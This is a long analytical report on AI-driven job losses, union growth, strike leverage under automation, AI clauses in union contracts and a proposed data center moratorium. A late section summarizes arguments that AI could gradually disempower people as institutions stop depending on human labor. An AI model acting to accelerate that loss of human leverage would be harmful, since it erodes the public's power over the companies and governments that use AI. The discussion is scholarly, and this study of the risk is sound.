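The strongest evidence of displacement is in hiring. Research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), found that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say most of the missing workers were never hired.

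They are careful about attributing the gap to AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT appeared, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Both would have reduced white-collar hiring even without AI. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued.

Studies that compare similar workers deal with some of these problems. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study of payroll records that Sanders cites, found a 16 percent fall in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, relative to workers in less exposed jobs. The study allowed for changes that affected a whole company, so cuts made everywhere in a company because loans had become expensive would not alone produce the result. Faisal reports that in August 2026 a study from the same Stanford lab found a gap of about 19 percent for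 workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations.

Recent graduates show a similar pattern. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that graduates whose degrees were most exposed to AI were initially 5 percentage points less likely to be employed. They earned 13 percent less, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the job market for some graduates, especially in computer science, has been as hard as in a major recession.

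These comparisons make it likely that AI is reducing the hiring of young people in some occupations. They cannot fully separate the effect of AI from the other troubles of the technology industry, which employs many of the most exposed workers and hired heavily during the pandemic. They also do not show how many jobs the whole economy has lost, since a graduate who fails to get a programming job may find other work.

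This kind of displacement is difficult for unions because graduates who are never hired, unlike employees facing layoffs, have no coworkers to organize with or employer to bargain with.

### Total unemployment

The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, far below the 10 to 20 percent that Amodei warned of. Rainey explains that the rate fell that month because the labor force, which includes only people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by about 178,000, and that economists consider this the wrong reason for it to fall. The labor force has shrunk by a million over the past year.

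Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that the Labor Department also removed 78,000 jobs from its figures for September and October. Economists disagreed about what was happening. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because he thinks most people who want to work already have jobs, leaving employers few others to hire. But hourly wages had risen only 3 percent in a year, less than prices, and a shortage of workers would normally push wages up faster.

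Layoffs remain rare. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record. This rules out mass dismissals across the economy so far, but not the hiring problem, because people who have never had a job usually can't claim those benefits.

The overall unemployment rate is too broad to show a modest effect from AI. The labor force has about 170 million people, so even if AI had caused all 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, and everyone who might have held them were still looking for work, the rate would be less than one percentage point higher. Many of them have found other work or stopped looking, which makes the effect smaller. A rate of 4 percent is therefore compatible with real harm to young office workers, but not with the collapse that some executives have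 predicted.

### Whose jobs are affected

Goldman finds weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In August 2026 the bank described AI's effects as limited to "a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October, its analysts thought the effects had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

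Nelson wants to help a different group of workers first: flight attendants, baristas, and warehouse and delivery workers. The Senate staff's model predicts heavy losses in some of these jobs too, but there is much less evidence of this so far.

| Occupation | Jobs replaced within ten years, Senate staff's model | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 83% | Goldman finds weaker employment |
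| Software developers | 54% | Fewer young people in exposed technology jobs |
| Fast food and counter workers, including baristas | 89% | No clear loss from AI |
| Stockers and order fillers | 76% | Large employers are automating warehouses |
| Heavy truck drivers | 47% | Driverless trucks on some Texas highways |

Flight attendants are not among the 20 occupations with the largest predicted losses. Federal safety rules require about one flight attendant for every 50 seats on an airliner, mainly to evacuate passengers in an emergency. An airline could use AI to schedule its crews or answer customers, but it could not replace the crews with robots unless the government changed the rules.

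Baristas are in the category with the highest predicted share of job losses, but Starbucks has moved away from cutting staff. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, told investors in April 2025 that the company had been wrong to think equipment could make up for having fewer people in its stores. Restaurants, hotels and other leisure businesses lost 31,000 jobs in November 2026, but one month's figure can't show whether AI contributed.

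Union Now is starting mostly with workers whom AI has barely affected. That makes sense if its purpose is to raise wages and union density. If the purpose is to organize people before AI displaces them, marketing departments and call centers are more urgent. Unions are weak in much of this work and will be hard to build in offices that have already stopped hiring.

### Amazon's robots

Amazon is the only employer on Nelson's list with large plans to automate jobs that Union Now wants to help organize. Sanders says that Bezos, its founder and executive chairman, wants to replace the 600,000 workers in its warehouses with robots. In internal documents that Karen Weise described in The New York Times in October 2025, a similar number refers instead to future hiring. Amazon's robotics team hoped automation would let the company avoid hiring more than 600,000 people in the United States by 2033,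 while selling about twice as many products. The team expected to avoid about 160,000 of those hires by 2027 and eventually wanted to automate 75 percent of the company's operations.

Amazon responded that the documents were incomplete and reflected the view of one team. The documents describe a goal that Amazon may not reach, because robots have often been harder to introduce than their designers expected. But the goal is plausible, because other companies have already made similar changes. The Senate staff quote Walmart executives as saying machines handled more than half the volume at its fulfillment centers, and a UPS executive as saying the company had moved the same volume of packages with three million fewer hours of work.

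Amazon has been more direct in public about its office staff. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told them in 2025 that he expected AI to reduce the corporate workforce within a few years, but also to create some new kinds of jobs.

If the warehouse plan works, Amazon could keep many current employees and hire fewer people to replace those who leave. Turnover is so high that the company could shrink a warehouse's staff within a year or two without dismissing anyone. Goldman's count of AI layoffs would include almost none of these lost jobs. This would still be displacement, because Amazon would have hired people for those jobs if machines had not done the work.

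Organizers at Amazon therefore have some time, but they may be organizing a workforce that has stopped growing. A union contract could raise labor costs and give the company another reason to automate. However, the robotics team drew up its plans when almost none of Amazon's American warehouses had a union, so staying non-union evidently doesn't protect workers from automation.

### How long it would take to double union membership

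Doubling union density from 10 to 20 percent would take about 14.7 million more members at the present size of the workforce. In California in 2025, unions won 80 percent of NLRB elections and gained about 48 members per victory. At those rates, 2,000 elections a year, a total the country has not exceeded since 2009, would add about 77,000 members annually, and doubling density would take about 190 years.

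This is a rough estimate, and California's workplaces may not be typical. It also leaves out government employees, airline workers, people whose employers recognize a union without an election, and new hires at workplaces that are already unionized. But even if the true number of new members were three times as high, doubling density would take more than 60 years. Unions also lose members whenever a unionized workplace closes or cuts staff. Overall, they had 3 million fewer members in 2025 than in 1983.

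Winning all three of Nelson's priority campaigns, at Starbucks, Delta and Amazon, would raise union density only from 10 percent to just under 11. Unionized Starbucks stores have about 17 baristas each, and if the other stores are similar, the company has about 170,000. Adding Delta's flight attendants and all of Amazon's American employees brings the total to about 1.2 million people, including Amazon managers, who have no right to organize.

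So far, even a surge of activism has done little for union membership. In 2023, which many people called the "Year of the Strike", 539,000 workers took part in 470 strikes, but White notes that membership did not rise significantly. Supporters could reply that big victories inspire other workers, as the first Starbucks elections did.

### The growth of the 1930s and 1940s

Unions have grown much faster before. Their membership rose from about 3.6 million in 1935, some 13 percent of workers outside farming, to about 14.3 million in 1945, more than 34 percent and the highest share ever. This growth followed a long decline through the 1920s, so anyone in 1932 who judged the movement's prospects by its recent record would have been badly wrong.

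The table shows how long it would take to add 14.7 million members at different speeds. The 1970s estimate combines the number of elections held then with California's recent win rate and number of new members per victory.

| Pace | New members a year | Years to double density |
|---|---|---|
| Recent NLRB elections | 77,000 | 190 |
| As many elections as in the 1970s | 290,000 | 50 |
| As many new members as in 1935–1945 | 1.1 million | 14 |
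| Same yearly rise in density as in 1935–1945 | 3.1 million | 5 |

The last row is the fairest comparison with the 1930s and 1940s, because the workforce was much smaller then. If unions could repeat that growth, they would reach 20 percent in about five years.

Conditions were very different then, though. Congress had just given workers a legal right to organize, and a single agreement with General Motors or U.S. Steel could cover tens of thousands of people, while an organizer who wins a Starbucks store today adds about 17 people. During the Second World War, employers were desperate for labor, and the federal government discouraged strikes but protected cooperative unions with rules that kept members from leaving. A new national fund could pay for more organizers, but it couldn't recreate those conditions.

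Unions grew in the 1930s despite high unemployment. About one worker in seven was out of work in 1937, the year of the breakthrough at General Motors, so job losses from AI would not necessarily make organizing impossible. But factories in the 1930s still needed their laid-off workers once demand recovered, while workers replaced by AI may not be called back.

### Comparing the two speeds

Goldman economist Joseph Briggs expects AI to displace up to 9 percent of workers, or about 15 million people, over about a decade, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Coincidentally, unions would need almost exactly that many new members to double their density. At the recent pace of union elections, about 20 people would be displaced for every one who gained a union.

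The forecast could be wrong in either direction. Briggs assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15 percent, and in August 2025 he and a colleague gave a range of 3 to 14 percent of workers displaced. Displacing 15 million people over ten years means 125,000 a month, more than ten times Goldman's June estimate of AI's current effect. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the June estimate is a net loss, but the forecast clearly depends on a large acceleration that has yet to happen.

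Briggs doesn't expect those changes to come gradually. He found that companies have mostly automated routine jobs during recessions, when they needed to cut costs anyway. The share of Americans in such jobs fell in the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, held steady in between and never recovered. If AI follows this pattern, the low layoffs of 2026 are a poor guide to layoffs in the next downturn. Goldman doesn't forecast a recession in 2027, but nobody can reliably predict when one will come. A recession would also be a bad time to strike, since an employer that is already cutting production loses little from a walkout.

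People who lose their jobs may struggle for a long time. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that displaced workers already take about five weeks longer to find a new job and those aged 35 and over fare worst.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to advance much faster than Goldman assumes. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every author thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is 13 months away. Even if unions immediately started growing as fast as they did in 1935–1945, union density would reach only about 12 percent by then.

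Job losses might not follow immediately. Employers would need time to reorganize, and warehouses and restaurants would still need robots, which take time to build and install. But if the group is right about AI's abilities, adoption may be faster than in the past, because AI could do much of the planning and engineering. Unions would then have a few years at most to grow.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's effects to arrive more slowly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They too expect its capabilities to improve quickly and call the technology transformative, but they argue that its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change. Narayanan has compared office work to a sandwich in which the meat shrinks while the bun grows, because AI does more of the core task and people spend more time checking and supervising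 it. Amodei himself has more recently argued that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will all do the remaining 10 percent.

In an essay that Lichtenberg describes, the political writer Richard Hanania argues that managers keep employees partly because they like having people to boss around and don't want to feel guilty about firing them. These motives may delay layoffs at a comfortable company, but they will probably matter less when a competitor has cut its costs or a recession has wiped out profits.

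Low unemployment and few AI layoffs in 2026 fit the slower view better, but the AI Futures Project would also expect both before the systems it describes arrive. The evidence on young workers shows that displacement has begun in some occupations, but not how fast it will spread.

Even a slow transition to AI would not save unions if they kept growing at their present rate. To double their density in 25 years, they would need a net gain of nearly 600,000 members a year, almost eight times the number of workers who now gain a union through NLRB elections. Between 1935 and 1945, unions added members at nearly twice the required rate, in a workforce less than a third as large.

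## What a union can win when an employer brings in AI

A union that already has members at a company can bargain over AI there without waiting for the labor movement to grow. An American employer generally has to bargain with a recognized union over layoffs and changes in pay and duties that result from new technology. Lawyers disagree about when the employer must also bargain over the decision to adopt the technology, but it doesn't have to accept the union's terms in either case.

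Weykamp (2026) points out in *Punching In* that without federal rules on AI at work, unions may have to win protections one contract at a time. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that bargaining has already produced limits on surveillance and protections against losing jobs to AI. How much a union can win depends largely on its bargaining leverage, meaning how much a strike costs the employer compared with the workers.

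### What a strike costs when machines keep working

Suppose a company has 1,000 workers who each earn $200 a day. It takes in $500,000 a day after paying for materials, and $200,000 of that goes on wages. If everyone strikes and all work stops, the company loses the $500,000 but saves the wages, so each day of the strike costs the company $300,000 and the workers $200,000.

Now suppose the company installs machines that can carry on part of the work without the strikers, but still employs all 1,000 people.

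| Work that continues during the strike | Income the company loses per day | Wages it saves per day | Net effect on the company | Pay the workers lose per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $200,000 | Loses $300,000 | $200,000 |
| A quarter | $375,000 | $200,000 | Loses $175,000 | $200,000 |
| Half | $250,000 | $200,000 | Loses $50,000 | $200,000 |
| 95 percent | $25,000 | $200,000 | Gains $175,000 | $200,000 |

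The workers give up the same pay in every case, while the company's loss shrinks quickly as machines take on more of the work. Once the machines can do 60 percent of it, a strike costs the company nothing, and beyond that point a strike saves it money. Real companies also permanently lose some customers during a strike, so a strike would keep hurting them until machines could do somewhat more of the work than the table suggests.

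Most companies would not keep all 1,000 people. If this one cut its staff to 500 when machines took over half the work, a strike would cost it $150,000 a day and the workers $100,000, the same ratio as before automation. But the company would still take in $250,000 a day from the machines with no wages to pay, so it could hold out much longer.

A strike fund helps workers stay out longer, but it doesn't increase the company's losses per day. Suppose each worker can afford to lose $6,000, or 30 days' pay. Strike pay of $100 a day would let them stay out for 60 days instead of 30. Before automation, the extra 30 days would raise the company's losses from $9 million to $18 million, and the fund would spend $6 million over the whole strike. If machines can do half the work and the company has kept all its staff, a 60-day strike would cost the company only $3 million, while the fund would still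 spend $6 million. If machines can do nearly all the work, the company would be better off financially with each extra day that donors pay for.

Automation can also increase workers' leverage. If the machines cannot run without the last 50 workers, those 50 can stop all work, costing the company $490,000 a day and themselves $10,000. The employer has a strong reason to replace them or automate their tasks, but until it does, they are very powerful. The strength of a strike therefore depends less on how many jobs AI has taken over than on whether the work can continue without the remaining workers.

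### Contracts that protect the strike itself

Dockworkers are still in this strong position. In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) struck for three days and stopped container traffic at 14 ports from Massachusetts to Texas, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*. The contract that followed raises pay by 62 percent over six years. Donald Trump also helped the union by backing it after he met its leaders that December.

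Some of the contract's technology rules help preserve the union's leverage by keeping cranes dependent on operators, who can stop them. The text, which the employers' group USMX publishes, bans fully automated terminals and remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes until the contract expires. Employers may run new yard cranes by remote control, but need at least one operator per machine whenever the cranes are serving ships and trucks at the same time.

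Actors have a more direct protection. Studios can now make a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of a performer's voice or likeness, and could in principle keep filming with replicas of striking performers. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract prevents most of this. Studios may not use a replica during a strike if they need the performer's consent and the performer could refuse to work, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The clause does not cover synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that aren't copies of anyone.

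### Notice and a chance to bargain

The clearest case of a union enforcing an AI clause is at the news site Politico. Its journalists belong to the NewsGuild, part of CWA, and ratified their first contract in 2024, three years after forming their union. Under the contract, Politico must give them 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces an AI tool that would materially change their duties or could lead to layoffs. The contract also requires human oversight of any AI Politico uses in newsgathering.

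An arbitrator ruled in November 2025 that Politico had broken these rules twice, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). One tool had published unedited summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice presidential debate near the top of the homepage. The other wrote 500-word reports for paying subscribers that cited the journalists' own articles, and no editor checked the reports. Both tools made factual errors. CWA's *Journalists Shut Down AI Slop at POLITICO* describes how, in 2026, after months of further talks, Politico agreed to shut down the second tool and not to revive the first.

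The journalists won without a strike because an arbitrator could enforce their existing contract. But the ruling came more than a year after the convention, and an employer with a tool that saved a lot of money might have accepted the risk of losing. The requirement for human oversight probably helped the journalists more than the notice period did. An employer can satisfy a notice clause by waiting 60 days and bargaining without agreeing to anything, whereas oversight takes somebody's time for as long as the tool is in use.

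Film and television writers have a weaker notice clause. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days in 2023 and won rules that stop studios from crediting AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. That contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out. The new contract keeps the 2023 protections and only partly addresses training. A studio that sells a license to train AI on scripts must notify the union and, if asked, meet to discuss it, "including remuneration, if any", according to WGA (2026).

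The clause applies only when an unaffiliated company pays a studio to help train a commercial system that is open to the public. A studio that trained its own private system on the same scripts would not have to give notice. WGA reports that members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456. The union's main goal was to rescue its health fund, which had run short partly because writers had less work. According to WGA's summary, the deal adds at least $321 million to the fund.

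Kaiser Permanente, a large health care company, agreed in 2025 to involve workers much earlier. Its agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions covers 62,000 nurses, technicians and others, and gives them a part in deciding which problems AI should solve, how to design the tools and how to train people to use them. The right to take part in these decisions does not include a right to veto them. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* reports that front-line staff were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew reassured them about it. This benefit to Kaiser may explain why it agreed.

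### Consent

Actors have gone further and can refuse some uses of AI. Their 2026 contract requires a performer's consent before a studio uses a replica to dub a performance into another language, which studios could previously do without consent. The rule applies to productions that begin filming in July 2027 or later. Over 91 percent of voting members approved the contract, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

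Requiring consent does not restrict synthetic performers such as Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", because there is nobody to ask. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the union was expected to propose that productions pay an actor's wage into a compensation fund whenever they use a synthetic performer, and that studios considered the idea a nonstarter. The studios instead agreed not to use a synthetic performer in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a digital replica. If they break this rule, the union can seek damages greater than the actor's lost pay.

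The contract does not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads SAG-AFTRA's staff, thinks the vagueness is useful because a studio can't be sure what an arbitrator would decide. He expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which would be awkward for a production that has already booked its crew and soundstage. The delay would matter less to a studio that planned a film around synthetic performers from the start.

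Dockworkers' previous contract gave them something closer to a veto. Employers could not introduce semi-automated equipment until both sides agreed on staffing and protections for workers, according to Fortune (2024). Now, if local talks fail after 120 days, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. If it can't, an arbitrator makes the final decision. An employer can therefore eventually get its equipment without the union's agreement, so Dennis Daggett, the union's executive vice president, overstated the new rules when he described them as requiring mutual consent.

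Fortune (2025) reports that ports gained more leeway to modernize but must hire workers when they do. A terminal owes $10,000 a day if an audit finds that it has broken the technology rules. That could be cheap for a terminal saving millions. The union's stronger remedy is its right to stop work if the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation. Few American unions have that right while a contract is in force.

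### Job guarantees and retraining

A few contracts explicitly protect jobs. In 2026 Eastern Illinois University agreed with its faculty union not to lay off anyone the union represents "as a direct result" of using generative AI, according to the American Federation of Teachers' guide to bargaining over AI (AFT, 2026). But the university could cite falling enrollment or a budget gap as the reason for a layoff, and the union would have to show that AI was the direct cause.

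Such a clause also wouldn't stop an employer from leaving jobs empty when people quit. The union for nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers at Yale calls this "passive automation" in a report on the university's use of AI. *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026) describes the report. A better clause would guarantee the number of positions as well as the jobs of the people who hold them. The dockworkers' minimum of one operator per crane works this way, because it still applies after the current operators retire.

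In the 1970s, the New York newspaper printers' local of the International Typographical Union accepted computerized typesetting in return for lifetime jobs for existing members. Their jobs were secure, but the newspapers had no need to hire more printers, and the union shrank as its members retired. *Organizing in the Digital Age* (2026) lists it among the unions that technology completely destroyed. What remained of the union merged into CWA.

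Contracts also provide for retraining, but it helps little unless a job follows. The dock contract requires employers to provide necessary training and to identify what new work a machine will create and which workers will do it. At Kaiser, the unions have a say in training, among other subjects. Neither arrangement would help someone whose whole occupation disappeared, so unions usually want a job guarantee as well as training.

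### Monitoring and shares of the gains

Limits on monitoring protect workers' privacy more than their jobs. Studios may use actors' fingerprints, palm prints and iris scans only for security or purposes related to the production. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, wants rules against surveillance in bathrooms and against firing people because a machine recommended it. Limits on monitoring can also slightly slow the replacement of workers, because recordings of people at work are useful for training machines to do the same work.

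Few unions have won a share of the money that automation saves. Dockworkers did so decades ago, when shipping companies began packing cargo into containers and needed far fewer people to load a ship. Employers generally pay three royalties of $1 a ton, dating from 1960, 1971 and 1977, on containerized cargo that members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) do not pack or unpack. Two of the royalties supplement wages and the third pays for health care.

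A payment per ton grows with the volume of trade even when the number of workers does not. But the rate is still $1, and a dollar in 1960 bought about what $11 buys now. A union negotiating a similar payment for AI would do better to ask for a percentage of the savings.

Actors have a small version of this. A studio that uses a replica the performer had made independently must pay at least the daily minimum rate. It must also pay residuals (payments for reruns and streaming) where a human performance would earn them.

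Unions in Europe often bargain for whole industries, and some are further along in bargaining over AI. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* reports that in a 2025 Eurofound survey, 20 percent of service-sector unions had an agreement dealing with AI and another 42 percent were in talks. These are shares of unions rather than workers, and they count a one-line promise to consult the same as a ban on layoffs.

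### What studies find about unions and technology

Employers often argue that unions hold back new technology. The best American evidence for this comes from Daniel Bradley, Incheol Kim and Xuan Tian, who in 2017 compared companies where a union narrowly won an election with companies where it narrowly lost. Close votes are partly a matter of luck, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Three years later, the unionized companies produced 8.7 percent fewer patents, and other inventors cited their patents less. But patents measure invention, and a warehouse or call center that buys an AI system from another company doesn't need patents of its own.

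John DiNardo and David Lee had used the same method in 2004 to study American union elections between 1984 and 1999. They found that narrow union victories had almost no effect on wages and only small effects on productivity, employment and business survival. That fits what has happened at Starbucks and Amazon, where winning a vote has not led to a contract. The finding is less relevant to strong unions like the dockworkers', because they rarely fight close elections.

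European workplaces with employee representatives use more robots, according to a 2021 study by Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini that used a survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 countries. This is a correlation, and successful companies may be more likely to have both, but it suggests that organized workers don't always resist machines. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) cites other studies in which workers' input benefited both workers and employers, because people who had helped choose a technology were more willing to make it work.

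The most useful study of what unions can protect comes from Germany, where unions are strong and elected works councils have a legal say in how companies introduce technology. Wolfgang Dauth and three colleagues compared regions and workers whose industries adopted robots at different rates between 1994 and 2014. Each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, or roughly 275,000 in all, but new service jobs made up for the loss. Companies cut the manufacturing jobs by hiring fewer young people, and manufacturing workers in the most exposed industries were more likely than others to stay with their employer, often doing different tasks.

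Many of the workers who stayed also earned less than they otherwise would have. The study compares exposure to robots, not the strength of unions, so it can't prove that unions and works councils saved those jobs. But they are probably part of the explanation, and the pattern looks much like "passive automation" at Yale. Unions seem better at protecting their current members from new technology than at protecting people who would have joined later.

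### A shorter week at the same pay

Sanders described to Fuller a 20-hour week at full pay. Whether an employer could afford it depends on its labor cost per unit, which is hourly pay divided by output per hour.

Suppose a worker earns $1,000 for 40 hours, or $25 an hour, and makes ten units an hour, so each unit costs $2.50 in labor. If the worker earns the same $1,000 for 20 hours, hourly pay doubles to $50, and the worker must make 20 units an hour to keep the labor cost per unit at $2.50. The table also shows the 32-hour week from Sanders's list of demands.

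| Hours per week | Hourly pay | Units per hour needed | Rise in output per hour | Years needed at 2 percent growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $25.00 | 10 | – | – |
| 32 | $31.25 | 12.5 | 25 percent | 11 |
| 20 | $50.00 | 20 | 100 percent | 35 |

These figures leave out the cost of the machines and give the entire gain to workers. If AI eventually raises productivity by 15 percent, as Goldman Sachs assumes, the week could fall to about 35 hours on the same terms. A 20-hour week would require a much larger productivity gain than Goldman expects, and workers would get no increase in real pay in the meantime.

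Even when output per worker rises, an employer may prefer layoffs to shorter hours. If 100 workers each become 25 percent more productive, the company can give everyone a 32-hour week and keep its weekly wage bill at $100,000. Or it can keep 80 people on 40 hours, produce just as much, and save $20,000 a week in wages, with 20 fewer people to insure. If it can sell a quarter more, it may keep everyone at 40 hours and sell the extra output.

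Workers could change that choice by striking, if a strike would cost the company more than it expects to save. A ban on layoffs would also help, because an employer that has to pay all 100 people anyway loses little by sending them home early when it does not need the extra hours. But it could still save $1,000 a week for each worker who left and was not replaced, so here too the union would need to protect positions.

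The United Auto Workers asked the Detroit carmakers for a 32-hour week at 40 hours' pay in 2023. The union had a large strike fund and won big raises, but not the shorter week. German metalworkers won a shorter week after striking for about seven weeks in 1984, and their standard week fell gradually from 40 hours to 35 by 1995. The economist Jennifer Hunt found in 1999 that their hourly pay rose enough to make up for the lost hours. She found little sign that the change had created jobs, though job creation had been the union's main argument for it.

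In a British trial in 2022, 61 companies volunteered to shorten the work week without cutting pay, and 56 of them chose to continue when the trial ended. They presumably volunteered because they expected it to work, and many did office work with meetings they could drop. A nursing home that cut its workers' week from 40 hours to 32 would have to hire more people to provide the same care.

Vishal Reddy negotiates for nursing home workers and runs WorkFour, a group that campaigns for a four-day week. He told Truthout (2026) that unions should give substantial funding to any local fight for a 32-hour week and find out whether workers would prefer a shorter week to AI dividends or a universal basic income. A single employer that agrees to a shorter week may lose business to competitors that don't. The 40-hour week spread to most American workplaces only after Congress required extra pay for longer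 hours in 1938, which put competing companies under the same rule.

### If AI can replace most workers

All of these gains depend on employers needing at least some of their workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they rely on people to work, pay taxes, buy things and fight wars. If AI could do most of this more cheaply across the economy, competition would push every company and government to use it, even those that would rather not. Institutions that no longer needed people would have less reason to respond to them.

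The process could happen without a rebellious AI or anyone planning to take power. It could also reinforce itself, as companies that had grown rich from AI used the money to influence laws and public opinion, making the remaining protections easier to remove. In the strike example, the entire workforce would be in the last row of the table, where refusing to work saves the employer money.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar case in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Governments that depend on oil revenue have less need for educated, productive citizens and have often invested little in them. Drago and Laine fear that AI will give every government and large company the same incentive.

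People who can't strike can still influence the government by voting. Retired Americans, for example, have made Congress very reluctant to cut Social Security. Oil wealth also hasn't ruined every country that has it. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it saves much of the money in a public fund. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that votes matter only while officials respect them, and that officials may find it easier to ignore them when they no longer depend on the public for taxes or soldiers. Norway's example suggests that a country should settle who will share in new wealth before it arrives.

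People will probably keep doing some jobs for a long time, because the law requires it or customers want a person. Airlines must carry flight attendants for safety. If the rest of the economy cannot run without such workers, they could have a lot of leverage, like the last 50 people in the strike example. But actors or waiters who keep their jobs only because customers prefer a person could not disrupt much by striking. Millions of displaced people would also be looking for work, so employers could replace strikers more easily unless the job required a license or long training.

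The argument that companies will always need workers because somebody has to buy their products is a weaker reply. Each company benefits from cutting its own wage bill even if all of them together lose customers, and they could increasingly sell to wealthy owners, governments and one another.

The argument that workers will lose power depends on AI that can do most jobs, and the job market of 2026 shows nothing close to that. But unions start to lose leverage much earlier, when machines can keep only a quarter or half of the work going during a strike. Unions that can still shut down their employers therefore have good reason to bargain over AI now and to ask for protections that would be hard to undo. The writers', actors' and dockworkers' agreements all expire between May and September 2030, though, and each union will then have to renegotiate its AI clauses with whatever leverage it has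 left.

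## Slowing AI by law, and why unions disagree about it

Union contracts cover only about one in nine American workers, so most have no contract that could limit how their employer uses AI. A federal law could protect them too, and union leaders broadly agree that Congress should regulate AI at work. They disagree about whether to stop building AI data centers, where companies train and run AI, until Congress does.

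Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026, less than three weeks before the Union Now rally. Sanders said Congress was far behind in understanding AI, and Ocasio-Cortez pointed to surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electric bills, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

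### What the bill would stop

Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a site counts as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill leaves undefined. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling for its hardware or equipment to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. This second test would keep companies from avoiding the law by claiming that a building isn't for AI, but it would also cover some large data centers built for other purposes.

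Nobody could start or continue building such a site, or upgrade an existing one. Data centers already running could stay open, but electricians on a half-finished building would lose that work as soon as the bill became law.

The bill has no end date. The halt would last until Congress expressly ended it and passed one or more laws to ensure that:

1. The federal government reviews AI products and approves them as safe before companies release them.
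2. Workers benefit from AI, through policies that prevent it from displacing them and that share AI companies' wealth with the public.
3. New data centers do not raise consumers' utility bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. Nearby communities can reject them, and the ones that go ahead create union jobs.

The last condition includes prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which set pay and conditions for everyone on a building site. Construction unions have sought these terms for decades, so Sanders is in effect offering them better jobs later if they give up work now.

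Some of the conditions would be very hard to meet. A law that prevented AI from displacing anyone, for example, would go further than any American union contract. However, Congress could repeal the halt without meeting the conditions, since one Congress can't bind the next.

The bill would also ban exports of AI chips and computers to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries have such laws, so the ban would cover most of the world. It is meant to stop companies from building abroad instead, though China makes some AI chips itself.

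Neither chamber had passed the bill by early December 2026. Sanders's version went to the Senate Commerce Committee in March. Ocasio-Cortez introduced hers on 24 June, according to the U.S. House's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reported nine Democratic cosponsors that week.

The November elections gave supporters some hope. Democrats won both chambers, and on 17 November a group of current and incoming House members urged Congress to pass the bill, as Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports. Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri also called for a moratorium that month, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

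But the bill expires with this Congress on 3 January 2027. If its sponsors reintroduce it, it will face the same obstacles in the Senate as the labor bills, and a possible veto by President Trump, whose administration wants more data centers. A Congress with enough votes to override a veto could presumably pass the safeguards directly and would have less need for a halt. Supporters could reply that a halt is much quicker to write than rules for every AI product and workplace, and that many voters already dislike data centers.

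### The press conference of 16 April

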